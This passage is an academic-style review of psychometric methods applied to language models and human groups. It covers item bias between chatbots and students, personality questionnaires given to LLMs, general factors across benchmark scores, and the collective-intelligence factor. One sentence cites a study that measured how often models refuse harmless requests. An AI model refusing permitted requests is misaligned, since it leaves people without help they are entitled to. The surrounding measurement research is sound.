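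Two chemistry experts tried to explain why the questions had been flagged. The chatbots did well on questions where students tend to share a common misconception, such as that table salt consists of atoms rather than ions. They did badly on diagrams, long calculations and questions with subtle wording. These explanations are plausible, but the experts knew whether each question favored the students or the chatbots before they explained it, and they didn't check the unflagged questions for the same features. The trouble with diagrams does fit what other studies have found about picture puzzles, and it means that part of the difference comes from reading images and has little to do with chemistry.

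Prior exposure is less of a worry in a study of the Thai bar exam, *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues, 2026), because three examiners wrote new essay questions for it, each worth 10 points. Forty-two law students and practitioners wrote their answers by hand under supervision. The researchers copied the answers of eight language models into the same kind of booklet and shuffled them in with the human answers, without telling the examiners that any models had taken part.

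| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 models | 3.00 | 5.25 | 4.88 | 13.12 |
| 42 people | 3.86 | 4.45 | 3.73 | 12.04 |
| Difference | −0.86 | +0.80 | +1.14 | +1.08 |

Three of the eight models (38%) and 15 of the 42 people (36%) reached the usual pass mark of 15, so the two groups look almost the same by total score. But the models did worse than the people on the first question, which depends on the difference between partners' duties to each other and their liability to outsiders. They did better on the other two, which Akarajaradwong and colleagues think can be answered by applying legal rules more mechanically.

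This illustrates how equal totals can hide different profiles, but as evidence of DIF it is weak. Take each model's score on question 1 and subtract its average on questions 2 and 3. The eight results range from −5.5 to 3.5, with an average of −2.1 and a standard error of 1.2. The same subtraction for the people's averages gives −0.2, so the gap could well be chance. (Gemini 3.1 Pro actually scored higher on question 1 than on either of the others.)

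Differences between examiners could also affect the comparison, because each examiner marked one question for everybody. The examiner who marked question 1 also re-marked some answers to question 2, and gave 1 or 2 points to three answers that the other examiners gave 6 to 8. These three answers reached the right conclusion but didn't cite a decisive section of the law. If models leave out such citations more often than people do, this examiner's strictness could explain part of the models' deficit on question 1.

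Other studies ask whether models and people find the same questions hard. They often use the Rasch model, in which the chance of a right answer depends only on the difference between the test taker's ability $\theta$ and the question's difficulty $b$:

$$P(\text{right}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta - b)}}.$$

*GAOKAO-Eval* (2024) tested models of the time on China's university entrance exam and found that their results followed human difficulty only loosely. *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used 15 fraction problems that 536 schoolchildren had answered. When Gemini 3.0 Flash, with reasoning switched on, was prompted to predict a typical pupil's answers, the difficulties estimated from its answers had a rank correlation of only 0.24 with those estimated from the children's. GPT-3.5, an older and much weaker model, had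 reached 0.87 in an earlier study with a different test.

Models that get nearly everything right make too few errors to show which questions are harder for them, so the newer model's results don't establish that its order of difficulty for fractions differs from that of pupils. Zhou and colleagues describe such models' answers as too accurate and too uniform. When the prompt listed which of five skills an imaginary pupil had mastered, the correlation rose to 0.86, and it reached 0.90 when the mix of pupils matched the real one. The model can reproduce the human order of difficulty when the prompt specifies which skills are missing. This is useful for trying out new questions, but it reflects how well the model simulates pupils, not its own ability.

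### Evidence from questionnaires

Researchers have run formal tests of factor structure mostly on questionnaires about personality and values. These questionnaires are easy to give to a model, but they rely on the model's descriptions of itself.

Peereboom and colleagues, whose personality questionnaire produced impossible or missing solutions for GPT models, also used a 42-question scale of "dark" traits such as sadism. GPT-3.5's and GPT-4's answers to different questions on this scale were too weakly related for a factor analysis to make sense. The researchers would have preferred a multi-group analysis, but that requires the expected factors to appear in each group separately, and they did not. Even the 365 people's answers to the main personality questionnaire fit the expected factors weakly, with a comparative fit index of 0.75, below the usual minimum of 0.90.

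In *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, Sühr and colleagues found that models often agreed both that they were introverted and that they were extraverted. The models' answers also did not show the five personality factors found in people. In *Fingerprinting LLMs through Survey Item Factor Correlation* (2025), none of six models reproduced the four styles of humour that a standard questionnaire distinguishes, while subsamples of the human participants agreed closely with one another.

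These studies mostly compared repeated runs of a few models. Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026), in *Personality Without Persons?*, asked whether Big Five questionnaires capture differences between models, and found that such differences made up only 3% of the variance in scores. Four of the five traits merged into one, with correlations of at least 0.92, so separate scores for a model's agreeableness and conscientiousness would measure nearly the same thing.

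The main dimension that Plisiecki and colleagues found across 45 questionnaires suggests the same thing. It had absolute correlations above 0.9 with questionnaires on empathy, mindfulness and emotion regulation, and the next dimension explained 12.0% of the variance, about a quarter as much as the main one. When the prompt asked the models to answer as a typical human, their answers to some questions varied less from model to model. A score built from those questions correlated at 0.86 with the main dimension, which suggests that the main dimension has a lot to do with how models present themselves. No people took the 45 questionnaires in this study, so it doesn't directly test invariance between people and models.

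Good reliability in both people and language models does not show that a test measures the same thing in both. *Can Large Language Model-Generated Responses Support Assessment Development?* (2026) compared people with personas played by a language model on questions about smartphone skills. Reliability was 0.938 for people and 0.937 for the personas, but people chose the lowest answer 13.7% of the time and the personas only 0.3%. The personas' answers also had a higher average and a narrower spread.

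These particular distortions mostly don't affect ability tests. A model that readily agrees with flattering statements gets no extra points on a matrix puzzle, because the puzzle has a correct answer.

There is also direct evidence that models' descriptions of themselves do not match their behaviour. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, wrote 300 questions about things on which models differ, such as refusing harmless requests, and asked 25 models each question 30 times. The answers yielded five factors, which were almost the same in both halves of the data. Then 151 people rated samples of the models' writing. On average, a model's description of itself correlated with these ratings at 0.09. Even for caution, which the raters judged most consistently, the correlation was −0.14.

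Ability tests are based on what a model does, so the failures of self-report questionnaires are weak evidence against them. The chemistry results are better grounds for doubt than all the personality studies together. Still, researchers could infer little about a questionnaire's structure among models from its good record with people, so reasoning tests also need to be checked on models.

### When the test fails and when nobody can run it

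A multi-group analysis needs many independent models, and few exist. If two subtests correlate at 0.5 among 20 independent models, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.07 to 0.77, so it would be hard to tell a strong loading from a negligible one. The interval is wider if the models are related.

Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) show that confirmatory factor analysis can be done on a large sample of language models, using more than 4,000 from a public leaderboard. They also found local dependence, which means that some questions were related to each other beyond what the factors explained. This violates the assumption, in the equation at the start of this section, that the errors of different questions are unrelated. The models' loadings also can't be compared with people's, because no comparable sample of people has completed the same benchmarks.

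A handful of models can show that a battery is *not* invariant, but finding no significant difference in such a small sample is poor evidence that it is. With ten independent models whose scores vary as much as people's, the average on a subtest has a standard error of about 0.3 standard deviations. That is precise enough to detect a subtest that is 2 standard deviations easier for models than expected from their anchor subtest scores. Ten models are too few to detect a difference of 0.3 standard deviations, though it could still change the composite score.

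Scores that vary little because they are near the ceiling have a similar effect. If every model repeats every list of digits correctly, the models' scores don't vary and so can't correlate with anything. Longer lists might separate the models, so memory for digits could still be related to other abilities among them. Testers can sometimes restore the variance with harder questions, but people then need to take those questions too, and most people may score near zero.

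Reports sometimes don't distinguish between a test of invariance that failed and one that nobody could run. GPT-4 Turbo gave identical answers, which Peereboom and colleagues could not analyse, and this is a different result from a completed analysis in which the human loadings don't fit. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), a study of 37 models that imitated survey respondents, states that some of its models failed to match the human structure only because the software never reached a solution. An analysis that could not run doesn't show whether invariance holds, so it can't support the claim that a model reasons better than the average person, which requires positive evidence that the intercepts are equal.

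When a full analysis is impossible, researchers often compare the loadings with Tucker's congruence coefficient,

$$\phi = \frac{\sum_j \lambda_j^{P} \lambda_j^{M}}{\sqrt{\sum_j (\lambda_j^{P})^2 \, \sum_j (\lambda_j^{M})^2}},$$

where $P$ stands for people and $M$ for models. A common rule treats 0.95 or more as equality. That is not especially strict, since two random halves of one human sample reached 0.984 to 0.988 in *Beyond Persona Prompting* (2026).

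The coefficient also tends to be high when all the loadings are positive, as they are in an intelligence battery. If four subtests have loadings of 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5 among people and 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 among models, $\phi$ is 0.94 even though the order is exactly reversed. *Plausible but Not Valid* shows why a chance baseline helps. For a questionnaire on engagement at work, the models' average congruence with people was 0.859, but random loadings gave 0.764. The coefficient also doesn't measure whether intercepts match, so even a perfect value wouldn't justify comparing averages.

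Another check, called person fit, can be done with a single language model. It tests whether one test taker's pattern of right and wrong answers is plausible given the question difficulties estimated from everyone else. Suppose an easy question has difficulty $b = -3$ and a hard one has $b = 3$. Under the Rasch model, people who get only the easy one right outnumber those who get only the hard one right by $e^6$, or about 400 to 1, whatever their ability. A language model that repeatedly gets the hard question in such pairs right and the easy one wrong does not behave like people with the same total score, so the norm table for that total doesn't describe it.

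Zeinfeld and colleagues report that researchers have already used models of this kind to pick out chatbot answers among those of students. The check needs only human data and one language model, run often enough to show which of its errors are stable. A good fit would not show whether the language model solves the questions as people do, and a language model with a perfect score fits trivially because it has made no errors to examine.

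## Interpreting a general factor found across language models

Comparing factor structures between people and language models requires a battery that both have taken. Researchers who only want to know how models differ from each other can use the results that developers and independent testers publish for hundreds of benchmarks. Several teams have analysed these results much as Spearman analysed school marks, and nearly all found a positive manifold, often a stronger one than among people. Krakauer concludes that AI models exhibit general intelligence "in strictly psychometric terms". Whether that tells us anything about the models depends on why their scores correlate.

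### Benchmarks as subtests

The researcher makes a table with one row per model and one column per benchmark, then correlates every pair of columns. Factor analysis or principal component analysis works on these correlations just as it does on those from an IQ battery, because the calculation requires only a table of numbers. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025), which uses this method, describes the analogy with human testing as mathematical rather than cognitive.

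Tables of language model benchmark scores have many missing entries. Everyone in an IQ test's norm group takes every subtest, but old models were never tested on the newer benchmarks, and developers stop reporting scores on the older ones. Krakauer collected scores for 39 models on 14 benchmarks from 2019 to 2025, and more than half of the cells were empty. Only 19 models had scores on all five of the main benchmarks. A researcher can drop the incomplete rows, which shrinks the sample, or fill the gaps with estimates from similar models, which assumes some of the regularity that the analysis is meant to detect.

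### What the studies found

The first study of this kind, *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023), analysed the scores of only 29 models on 27 tasks. Scores on different tasks correlated at 0.56 on average. Three factors described the results best: comprehension, reasoning, and language modelling (predicting the next word of a text). Together they explained 82% of the variance. The factors correlated with each other at 0.22 to 0.51, so a general factor could still sit above them, as $g$ sits above the broad abilities in people. The statistical fit was poor, and 17 of the models came from two companies, OpenAI and Cohere.

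David Ilić and Gilles Gignac used a much larger sample in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive like capabilities in large language models*. They downloaded the scores of 3,862 models from a public leaderboard in March 2024, and removing near-duplicates left 591. Scores on their 12 tests correlated at 0.73 on average. They had expected four broad abilities from CHC theory to appear below the general factor, but a statistical model with that structure produced negative variances, which are impossible. After looking at the data, they settled on a model with a general factor that accounted for 65.6% of the variance and one smaller factor for knowledge and reading.

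Nine of the battery's 12 tests consisted of questions from MMLU, and the three general knowledge tests correlated with each other at 0.98 to 0.99, so to some extent the study measured correlations between parts of the same exam. Ilić and Gignac accept that this narrowness probably inflated the general factor, but they point out that even the verbal subtests of the Wechsler scales correlate at only 0.55 to 0.60 among people.

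They also suggest that models' scores correlate more strongly than people's because the models' tests are more reliable, with hundreds of questions and no effects of fatigue. Measurement error does weaken correlations. Two human subtests that correlate at 0.50 with reliabilities of 0.88 would correlate at about 0.55 if their reliabilities rose to 0.97, the median in the model data. Starting from reliabilities of 0.75, which may be more realistic, they would reach 0.65, which closes only part of the gap to 0.73.

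Later studies report even larger shares. Haznitrama and colleagues factor-analyzed the scores of 156 models on 10 standard benchmarks. A single factor explained 75% of the variance, and every benchmark loaded on it above 0.76. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) reports that the first component explained 95% of the variance in the scores of ten models on 23 cybersecurity tasks. By contrast, Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports that the first component explained only about half of the variance in its data.

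| Study | Models | Tests | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 varied language tasks | Three factors, 82% together |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12, nine of them from MMLU | General factor, 65.6% |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 standard benchmarks | One factor, 75% |
| Krakauer | 19 with complete scores | 5 on knowledge, mathematics, science and programming | First component, 90% |
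| *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* | 10 | 23 cybersecurity tasks | First component, 95% |

A large share of explained variance does not indicate great generality. The 95% figure comes from the narrowest set of tasks in the table, and from so few models that the first component would explain about a quarter of the variance even if the scores were unrelated. Epoch AI's much lower figure comes from a mix of tasks that includes mathematics, programming, video questions and operating a computer.

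Some of the percentages also measure different things. After a correction for release dates, a first component explains 77% of the variance, which Krakauer calls comparable to Ilić and Gignac's 65.6%. But the 65.6% is the share explained by a factor, which excludes the variance specific to each test. Ilić and Gignac's 12 tests have an average correlation of 0.73, so their first component would explain at least 75%. The two results are therefore closer than they appear in Krakauer's comparison.

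### Achievement or intelligence

Spearman began his work on the general factor with school marks, so the factor appears in tests of what people have learned as well as in tests of how they handle new problems. Finding one across language models therefore can't show whether their scores reflect intelligence or achievement (knowledge and skill already acquired).

Ilić and Gignac had several reasons to suspect that the general factor reflected achievement rather than intelligence. Gignac's definition of intelligence requires a novel goal, but language models have trained on vast amounts of text about the tests' subjects. Most of the tests asked about school and university subjects such as law, history and algebra. None measured fluid intelligence well, since two of the three meant to measure it were mathematics questions. Models at the time also often failed to transfer abilities from one setting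 to another.

Ilić and Gignac recall a challenge that the psychologist Douglas Detterman set in 2011, after IBM's Watson computer beat two champions of the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. Detterman proposed giving computers a new set of IQ tests written by experts. At the first level, a computer's makers could supply data and algorithms after seeing what the tests required, much as IBM had prepared Watson for the quiz. At the second, the computer would have to rely on the data and algorithms it already had, and Detterman would count only success at this level as intelligence. Ilić and Gignac accept that language models meet the second condition to some extent, because developers know they shouldn't train on the tests.

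They named their factor "artificial general ability" and left the question open. Krakauer reports that they concluded in favour of achievement, but that is a stronger claim than they made. Half the models in their sample had about 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) or fewer, which was small even in 2024, so the failures they had in mind are weak evidence about today's best models.

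### How progress alone produces a general factor

Suppose that five benchmarks have no ability in common. Every company has five separate teams, for arithmetic, history, programming, translation and chess, and nothing one team does helps another. Each year, all five teams improve their part of the model by about the same amount. The score of model $i$ on benchmark $j$ is then

$$x_{ij} = t_i + e_{ij},$$

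where $t_i$ depends only on the release date and $e_{ij}$ is independent noise. Any two benchmarks correlate at

$$r = \frac{\sigma_t^2}{\sigma_t^2 + \sigma_e^2}.$$

If the trend has four times the variance of the noise, $r$ is 4/5, or 0.8. The formula for the first component's share then gives (1 + 4 × 0.8)/5, or 84%, for five such benchmarks. That is a far larger share than in any human battery, although no model in the example has a general ability.

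If the sample includes only models of similar date, the variance of the trend might be a quarter of the variance of the noise. The correlation between benchmarks would then fall to 0.25/1.25, or 0.2, and the first component's share of the variance would fall to 36%, not so far above the 20% that five unrelated benchmarks would give. The trend's variance is 16 times smaller than before, so its standard deviation is four times smaller. With steady progress, sampling models from one year instead of four would produce this reduction.

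Children show the same effect. Among pupils aged 6 to 16, vocabulary correlates with shoe size because both increase with age. An IQ test avoids this problem by comparing each child with others of the same age, whereas most studies of models pool old and new models. Epoch AI warns of a similar problem in its own data, in which the median rank correlation between benchmarks is 0.73. One of its benchmarks, METR Time Horizons, measures the length of tasks that models can complete and covers models from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025. Models released that far apart will rank in the same order on almost any test. Another benchmark, Fiction.liveBench, covers only models released since December 2024, and their order may well differ from one benchmark to the next.

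Krakauer tested how much of the general factor was due to progress over time by fitting a straight line to each benchmark's scores by release date and analysing what was left. Release date explained between 47% and 72% of the variance in each benchmark's scores. Removing this trend reduced the first component's share of the variance on the five main benchmarks from 90% to 77%. If progress explained the whole factor, as in the five-teams story, that share should have fallen to chance level, which is below about 41% in most samples of 19 models and five benchmarks. Progress over time therefore accounts for only part of the general factor in these data. It may account for more than the 13-point drop, though, because progress sped up in 2024 and a straight line doesn't capture that change. Models released in the same months would then fall on the same side of the line on every benchmark, leaving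 some of the trend in the data.

### The fall from 92% to 64%

Krakauer also divided the models into four periods and analysed each one separately, using four benchmarks: MMLU, GSM8K, MATH (competition mathematics) and HumanEval (programming).

| Period | Models | First component |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
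| From September 2024 | 4 | 64% |

Krakauer's explanation is that in the second period all the companies used the same method, training bigger models on more text, so the models improved on everything together. Reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek R1, which work through a problem at length before answering, appeared in the last period. This helps more with hard mathematics than with recalling facts, so the ranking of the models would start to depend on the benchmark.

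This explanation is plausible, but four models are too few to confirm it or to show that the old pattern has gone. Even if scores on four benchmarks were unrelated, the first component would explain about 60% of the variance on average in a sample of four models. And if two benchmarks truly correlate at 0.9, a sample of that size can give a correlation anywhere from about −0.45 to 1. Krakauer says the usual significance test can't be applied to this period and treats the result as descriptive.

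Another possible reason for the drop is that by late 2024 the best models scored near full marks on some of these benchmarks. This would lower the correlations even if the models had not become more specialised.

Krakauer puts more weight on a smaller decline in the first component's share of the variance, from 92% to 77%, between the second and third periods on five benchmarks. In both periods the first component is clearly larger than expected by chance, but the decline is less certain. The two shares correspond to average correlations of about 0.90 and 0.71, and with seven models per period, a difference of that size in any one correlation is less than one standard error.

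Krakauer also bases an argument for specialisation on what remains after subtracting the first component from all 19 models' scores. Seven of the ten correlations between benchmarks then turned negative, and the average of all ten was −0.24, which Krakauer interprets as models gaining one ability at the expense of another. But the subtraction alone produces such an average. The five benchmarks had almost equal weights in the first component, so removing it is much like subtracting each model's own average. Each model's remaining scores must then add up to roughly zero, and five numbers that add up to zero correlate at −0.25 on average. Only departures from −0.25 are informative. For example, MATH and GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, still correlated at 0.59, so they probably share something that the other benchmarks don't.

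### Size, training data, relatives and targets

Models released at the same time still differ in size. Anthropic released Claude 3 in small, medium and large versions at once, and one would expect the large one to do better on most benchmarks. Ilić and Gignac found a correlation of 0.54 between the number of parameters and the general factor, with the steepest gains below 10 billion parameters. In Burnell and colleagues' data, the logarithm of size correlated at 0.70 with comprehension, 0.51 with reasoning and 0.49 with language modelling.

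Size and general ability may not be competing explanations. A bigger network might be better at one thing that every task requires, in which case size would help cause a real general ability. Or it might have room for more law, more chess and more French, with no connection between them. Both possibilities would produce the same correlations between test scores.

Krakauer also mentions that all these models learn from overlapping collections of internet text. Overlap alone can't produce a correlation, because what the models share doesn't make their scores differ. But if one developer has collected twice as much text as another, or cleaned it better, its model will answer more questions correctly in nearly every subject. Leaked answers to popular benchmarks, which tend to be in the same large collections, would have a similar effect.

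Related models can also distort the correlations between tests. A leaderboard might contain 1,000 models, half of them slightly altered copies of base model A and half of base model B. Scores in history and mathematics would then correlate at nearly 1 if A is better at both subjects, and at nearly −1 if A is better at one and B at the other. In both cases, the correlation reflects only the difference between the two base models. Ilić and Gignac tried to avoid this problem by removing models with similar names and the same number of parameters, but this would miss a copy with a new name. They obtained much the same results with 591, 1,599 and 2,415 models, which suggests that obvious duplicates had little effect but is weaker evidence about models that share a base.

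Finally, developers know which benchmarks people will judge them by and work to raise their scores on all of them. Epoch AI describes two worlds that would produce much the same benchmark scores: a "deep" world, where one underlying ability governs performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, and a "contingent" world, where the abilities are separate and developers invest in each because customers want them all.

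Epoch AI sees a hint of the contingent world in its second component, which was barely distinguishable from noise. This component contrasted tasks in which a model acts on its own, such as operating a computer, with vision and advanced mathematics. The five highest-scoring models on it were all versions of Claude, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI. Anthropic had concentrated on programming agents, but this hadn't made its models exceptional at mathematics. Epoch AI admits that this isn't very strong evidence. A better test would be whether the general factor predicts scores on a new benchmark for an unusual skill that no developer has trained for, but outsiders don't know which skills those are.

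### Separating scale from capability

Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, tried to account for model size by including it in the factor model. The study used the scores of 4,395 open models on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, which includes puzzles about logic, dates and sarcasm. The average rank correlation between tasks was 0.64, and it fell to 0.48 after Kearns removed what size predicted for each task. By the share formula, that lowers the first component's share of the variance from about 66% to about 51%, so size explains part of the general factor, but most of it remains.

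The structured capabilities model, as Kearns calls it, adds to the ordinary factor model a second equation, in which each capability depends partly on size:

$$x_j = \sum_k \lambda_{jk} f_k + e_j, \qquad f_k = w_k \log N + r_k.$$

Here $x_j$ is the score on task $j$, $e_j$ is its error, $f_k$ is capability $k$, and $N$ is the number of parameters. The remainder $r_k$ is how far a model's capability $k$ is above or below what its size predicts. Two models with 7 billion parameters can therefore differ in capability, while a model with 70 billion is predicted to be more capable than a model with 7 billion. Kearns also corrects the scores for guessing and stretches them near the bottom and the top, since accuracy tends to follow an S-shaped curve as models grow.

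In the ordinary model, one factor accounted for 72% of the tasks' shared variance. In the structured model, the two largest factors accounted for 41% and 36%. Kearns concludes that the general factor was an illusion, a proxy for the language models' size, but the thesis's own results don't support this. Another version of the structured model stretched the scores in the same way but left out size, and its largest factors accounted for 41% and 37%. The change of scale evidently split the large factor, and adding size made almost no difference. The structured model also allows its factors to correlate with one another, so those correlations could still reflect a general ability.

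Kearns then tested how well the capabilities predict performance on a task not used to estimate them. For each task, Kearns estimated the capabilities from the other 18, used the weakest 80% of language models to learn how scores on the held-out task depend on those capabilities, and predicted the scores of the strongest 20%. The rival method, observational scaling laws, makes the same kind of prediction from principal components.

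| Prediction from | Average squared error |
|---|---|
| Structured capabilities | 1.156 |
| Principal components | 1.473 |
| Size alone | 3.561 |

Both methods did much better than size alone, so scores on other benchmarks provide a good deal of information about a model that its size does not. The structured model's advantage over the other method is less convincing. It won on 12 of the 19 tasks, and would win at least that many 18% of the time by chance alone. About 70% of its average advantage came from one task, which involves working out when someone could have been at a certain place. Kearns reports that the difference between the methods is not statistically significant (p = 0.64).

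### What the factor is good for

A factor can be useful for prediction even if nobody knows what causes it. In *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026) compiled a table of published scores for 84 recent models on 133 benchmarks, with only 23% of the entries filled. Two numbers per model were enough to reproduce most of the table. Given a model's scores on five benchmarks, their method predicted its other scores with a median error of 3.93 points out of 100. It also ordered 92.1% of model pairs correctly on a given benchmark, excluding pairs whose scores differed by less than five points. When the method was fitted only to earlier models and given five scores for each of 27 new ones, its median error was 4.83 points.

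Running every benchmark can cost thousands of dollars and take days, but because of the general factor, someone choosing between two models can run five tests and get a good idea of the rest. Epoch AI's scale also uses the general factor, and can compare old models with new ones even after the old models' benchmarks have become too easy. A score far from its prediction may mean that the developer trained for that benchmark, that the answers leaked, or that the model has an unusual strength, and a tester can then find out which.

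These predictions hold for tasks like those in the table, as long as developers keep improving everything at once. In the study by Haznitrama and colleagues, the combined score on three neuropsychological tests correlated at 0.86 with the average of 11 standard benchmarks across ten models. The picture version of the matrix puzzles alone correlated with that average at 0.09. With so few models, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.7, but predicting a model's score on a picture-based IQ test from its general factor would be unwise.

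For the same reasons, a general factor among models doesn't show that they have the $g$ found among people. Both are calculated the same way, but any of the explanations above could produce the factor in models, and none involves the brain processes or childhood growth that may produce it in people. A strong factor also doesn't mean that models and people find the same things hard. Haznitrama and colleagues compared which versions of their tasks were hardest for people and for models. The rank correlation between two people was typically 0.79. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had similar correlations with people, at 0.72 and 0.79, while the other eight models had correlations near zero or below.

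A model's score on the factor compares it with the other models in the sample, not with people. Krakauer's scale runs from 0 for Llama 2 70B Chat, the weakest of the 19 models with complete scores, to 100 for o1-preview, the strongest. GPT-4 scores 58. Adding a stronger model to the sample would lower GPT-4's score, even though its answers would be the same.

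## Testing whether group performance has one general factor

Researchers can apply factor analysis to the test scores of groups, just as they can to those of individual people or language models. If groups that do well on one task tend to do well on the rest, the analysis will find a general factor, called the c factor (c for collective intelligence). Researchers have disagreed since 2010 about whether this factor exists, sometimes when analyzing the same data.

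### How a group battery works

A group battery has to sample the kinds of tasks that groups do together. Researchers usually use the social psychologist Joseph McGrath's 1984 scheme as a guide. It sorts group tasks into four broad kinds: generating ideas or plans, choosing an answer, negotiating, and carrying something out. These tasks differ in how much and in what way members must coordinate. When a group lists uses for a brick, each member can add to the list, but when it divides scarce resources, the members have to agree.

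The group gives one joint answer to each task and gets one score for it. *Reading the Mind in the Eyes or Reading between the Lines* (Engel, Woolley and colleagues, 2014) describes an online version of the test in which four people at separate laptops work on the same task at the same time. Each task lasts 2 to 10 minutes, then the next one starts automatically, and the whole battery takes 64 minutes. The groups brainstorm, solve matrix puzzles and a Sudoku, unscramble words, estimate quantities from pictures and copy text into a shared document. Engel and colleagues added memory and detection tasks, such as finding the most frequent object in a grid.

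The researcher then correlates the task scores across groups and runs a factor analysis. A group's c score is a weighted average of its task scores, with larger weights for tasks more closely related to the factor. Each group counts as one case, so a study of several hundred people may have fewer than a hundred cases.

### The studies of 2010

The idea of a c factor comes from *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups* (Woolley, Chabris and colleagues, 2010). Woolley and colleagues tested 699 people in two studies, the first with 40 groups of three and the second with 152 groups of two to five. They took their standard from individual testing, where they said the first factor usually explains 30% to 50% of the variance. A 2021 review by Rowe and colleagues lists three criteria in the 2010 paper. The first factor had to explain that same share of the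 variance, explain at least twice as much as the next factor, and not be explained by the members' individual intelligence.

The first factor explained 43% of the variance in the first study and 44% in the second, while the next factor explained 18% and 20%. A single-factor model fitted the data well in both studies.

These percentages require only weak correlations. By the formula for the first component's share, five tasks reach 43% when they correlate at an average of

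$$r = \frac{5 \times 0.43 - 1}{4} = 0.29.$$

The ten correlations between the five tasks in the first study averaged 0.28. They ranged from 0.12, between brainstorming and moral reasoning, to 0.50, between matrix puzzles and typing.

The lower bound of 30% is also easier to reach with a short battery, because ten tasks need an average correlation of 0.22 but five need only 0.125. Woolley and colleagues estimated that chance becomes an unlikely explanation for a first factor once its eigenvalue exceeds 1.38, which is 28% of the variance of five tasks. A first factor explaining 30% of the variance would therefore have met the criterion but barely exceeded the threshold for chance. Their results were well above that threshold.

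When Woolley and colleagues used a method that leaves out the variance specific to single tasks, the factor explained 31% of the variance in the first study and 35% in the second. Even these averages hide large differences between tasks. Rowe and colleagues collected the factor loadings, and the square of a loading is the share of a task's variance that the factor explains:

| Task | Loading, first study | Variance explained | Loading, second study | Variance explained |
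|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix puzzles | 0.73 | 53% | 0.61 | 37% |
| Typing | 0.69 | 48% | 0.48 | 23% |
| Planning a shopping trip | 0.57 | 32% | 0.23 | 5% |
| Moral reasoning | 0.36 | 13% | 0.11 | 1% |
| Brainstorming | 0.32 | 10% | 0.58 | 34% |

The second study's loadings come from an analysis of ten tasks, five of which only some groups did. The average squared loading was only 22%. If a single factor produced the correlations between these tasks, a first component with these loadings would explain about 29% of the variance, just under the 30% that Woolley and colleagues required. The 44% they reported seems to describe only the five tasks that every group did, since their test of fit has the degrees of freedom of a five-task model.

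Across eight samples from several teams, Rowe and colleagues found an average squared loading of 30%, while the first component accounted for an average of 43% of total variance. Some methodologists want an average squared loading of at least 50% before they accept a factor, but Rowe and colleagues point out that individual intelligence tests can also fall short of this. When 85 students took a short IQ test with four parts, a single factor fitted their scores very well and had an average squared loading of 30%. By this measure, the c factor is about as strong as $g$ was in that test.

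### The reanalysis and the reply

In *The Structure of Group Task Performance*, Credé and Howardson (2017) reanalysed data from six published samples and concluded that the evidence for collective intelligence was generally weak. Credé, an organisational psychologist, thinks groups are too complicated for one general factor to predict how well they work. He said in the World Economic Forum's *We've just uncovered a surprising fact about teamwork* (2017) that leadership, communication and decision-making skills all affect a team's performance.

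Credé and Howardson's main objection was that the general factor explained very little of the variance in many of the tasks, because many correlations were weak and some were negative. Woolley, Kim and Malone (2018) replied in *Measuring Collective Intelligence in Groups* that Credé and Howardson had misinterpreted this evidence. Rowe and colleagues' later count of correlations in 12 samples gives both sides some support. Of 171 correlations, 163 were positive, which is close to a positive manifold, but 101 of the positive ones were below 0.30. Test batteries for individuals also contain some weak and negative correlations, and John Carroll's survey still found a general factor in them.

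More data have made it clear that the average correlation between tasks is above zero, at least on one battery. Riedl, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups*, pooled 22 studies with 5,279 people in 1,356 groups. The average correlation was 0.27, almost the same as in 2010, and the first factor explained 44% of the variance on average. Rowe, Hattie and Munro (2024), in *High-performing teams*, object that all 22 studies came from Woolley's circle and used the online battery developed at MIT, and that the pool left out other teams' published studies. The pooled data can therefore show that the result replicates when the same researchers use much the same tasks, but not that it would appear with other tasks.

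A correlation of 0.27 is well below the 0.45 to 0.50 typical of cognitive tests given to individuals. Measurement error could explain some of the difference, since a group may spend only a few minutes on each task. If every task had a reliability of 0.60, an observed correlation of 0.27 would correspond to 0.27/0.60, or 0.45, between error-free scores. Testers would need to give groups parallel versions of each task to measure the tasks' reliability.

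Credé and Howardson also suspected that some groups had made little effort or had misunderstood the instructions. A few such groups can produce a general factor on their own. Suppose two tasks are unrelated among groups that try, and a share $q$ of the groups don't try and score $d$ standard deviations lower on both. The tasks will then correlate at

$$r = \frac{q(1-q)d^2}{1 + q(1-q)d^2}.$$

If two groups in forty score 3 standard deviations lower, $r$ is 0.30, slightly more than the average in the first study of 2010.

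That study's published figures give some reason for suspicion. The lowest group score on the matrix puzzles was 2, about what random guessing would give if there were 18 puzzles with eight options each. Yet every group had at least one member who had scored 8 or more on similar puzzles when working alone. The lowest score for the shopping trip was also about 3 standard deviations below the mean. If the same group came last on both tasks, leaving that group out would reduce the correlation between the two tasks from 0.38 to 0.19.

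But low effort on every task can't explain the whole pattern. On typing and brainstorming, the lowest-scoring group was only 1.7 standard deviations below the mean, so no group did extremely badly on everything. The correlation between matrix puzzles and typing, the strongest in the study, would still be at least 0.44 without the group that scored 2. Woolley, Kim and Malone also reply that the data don't support treating effort as a statistical artifact.

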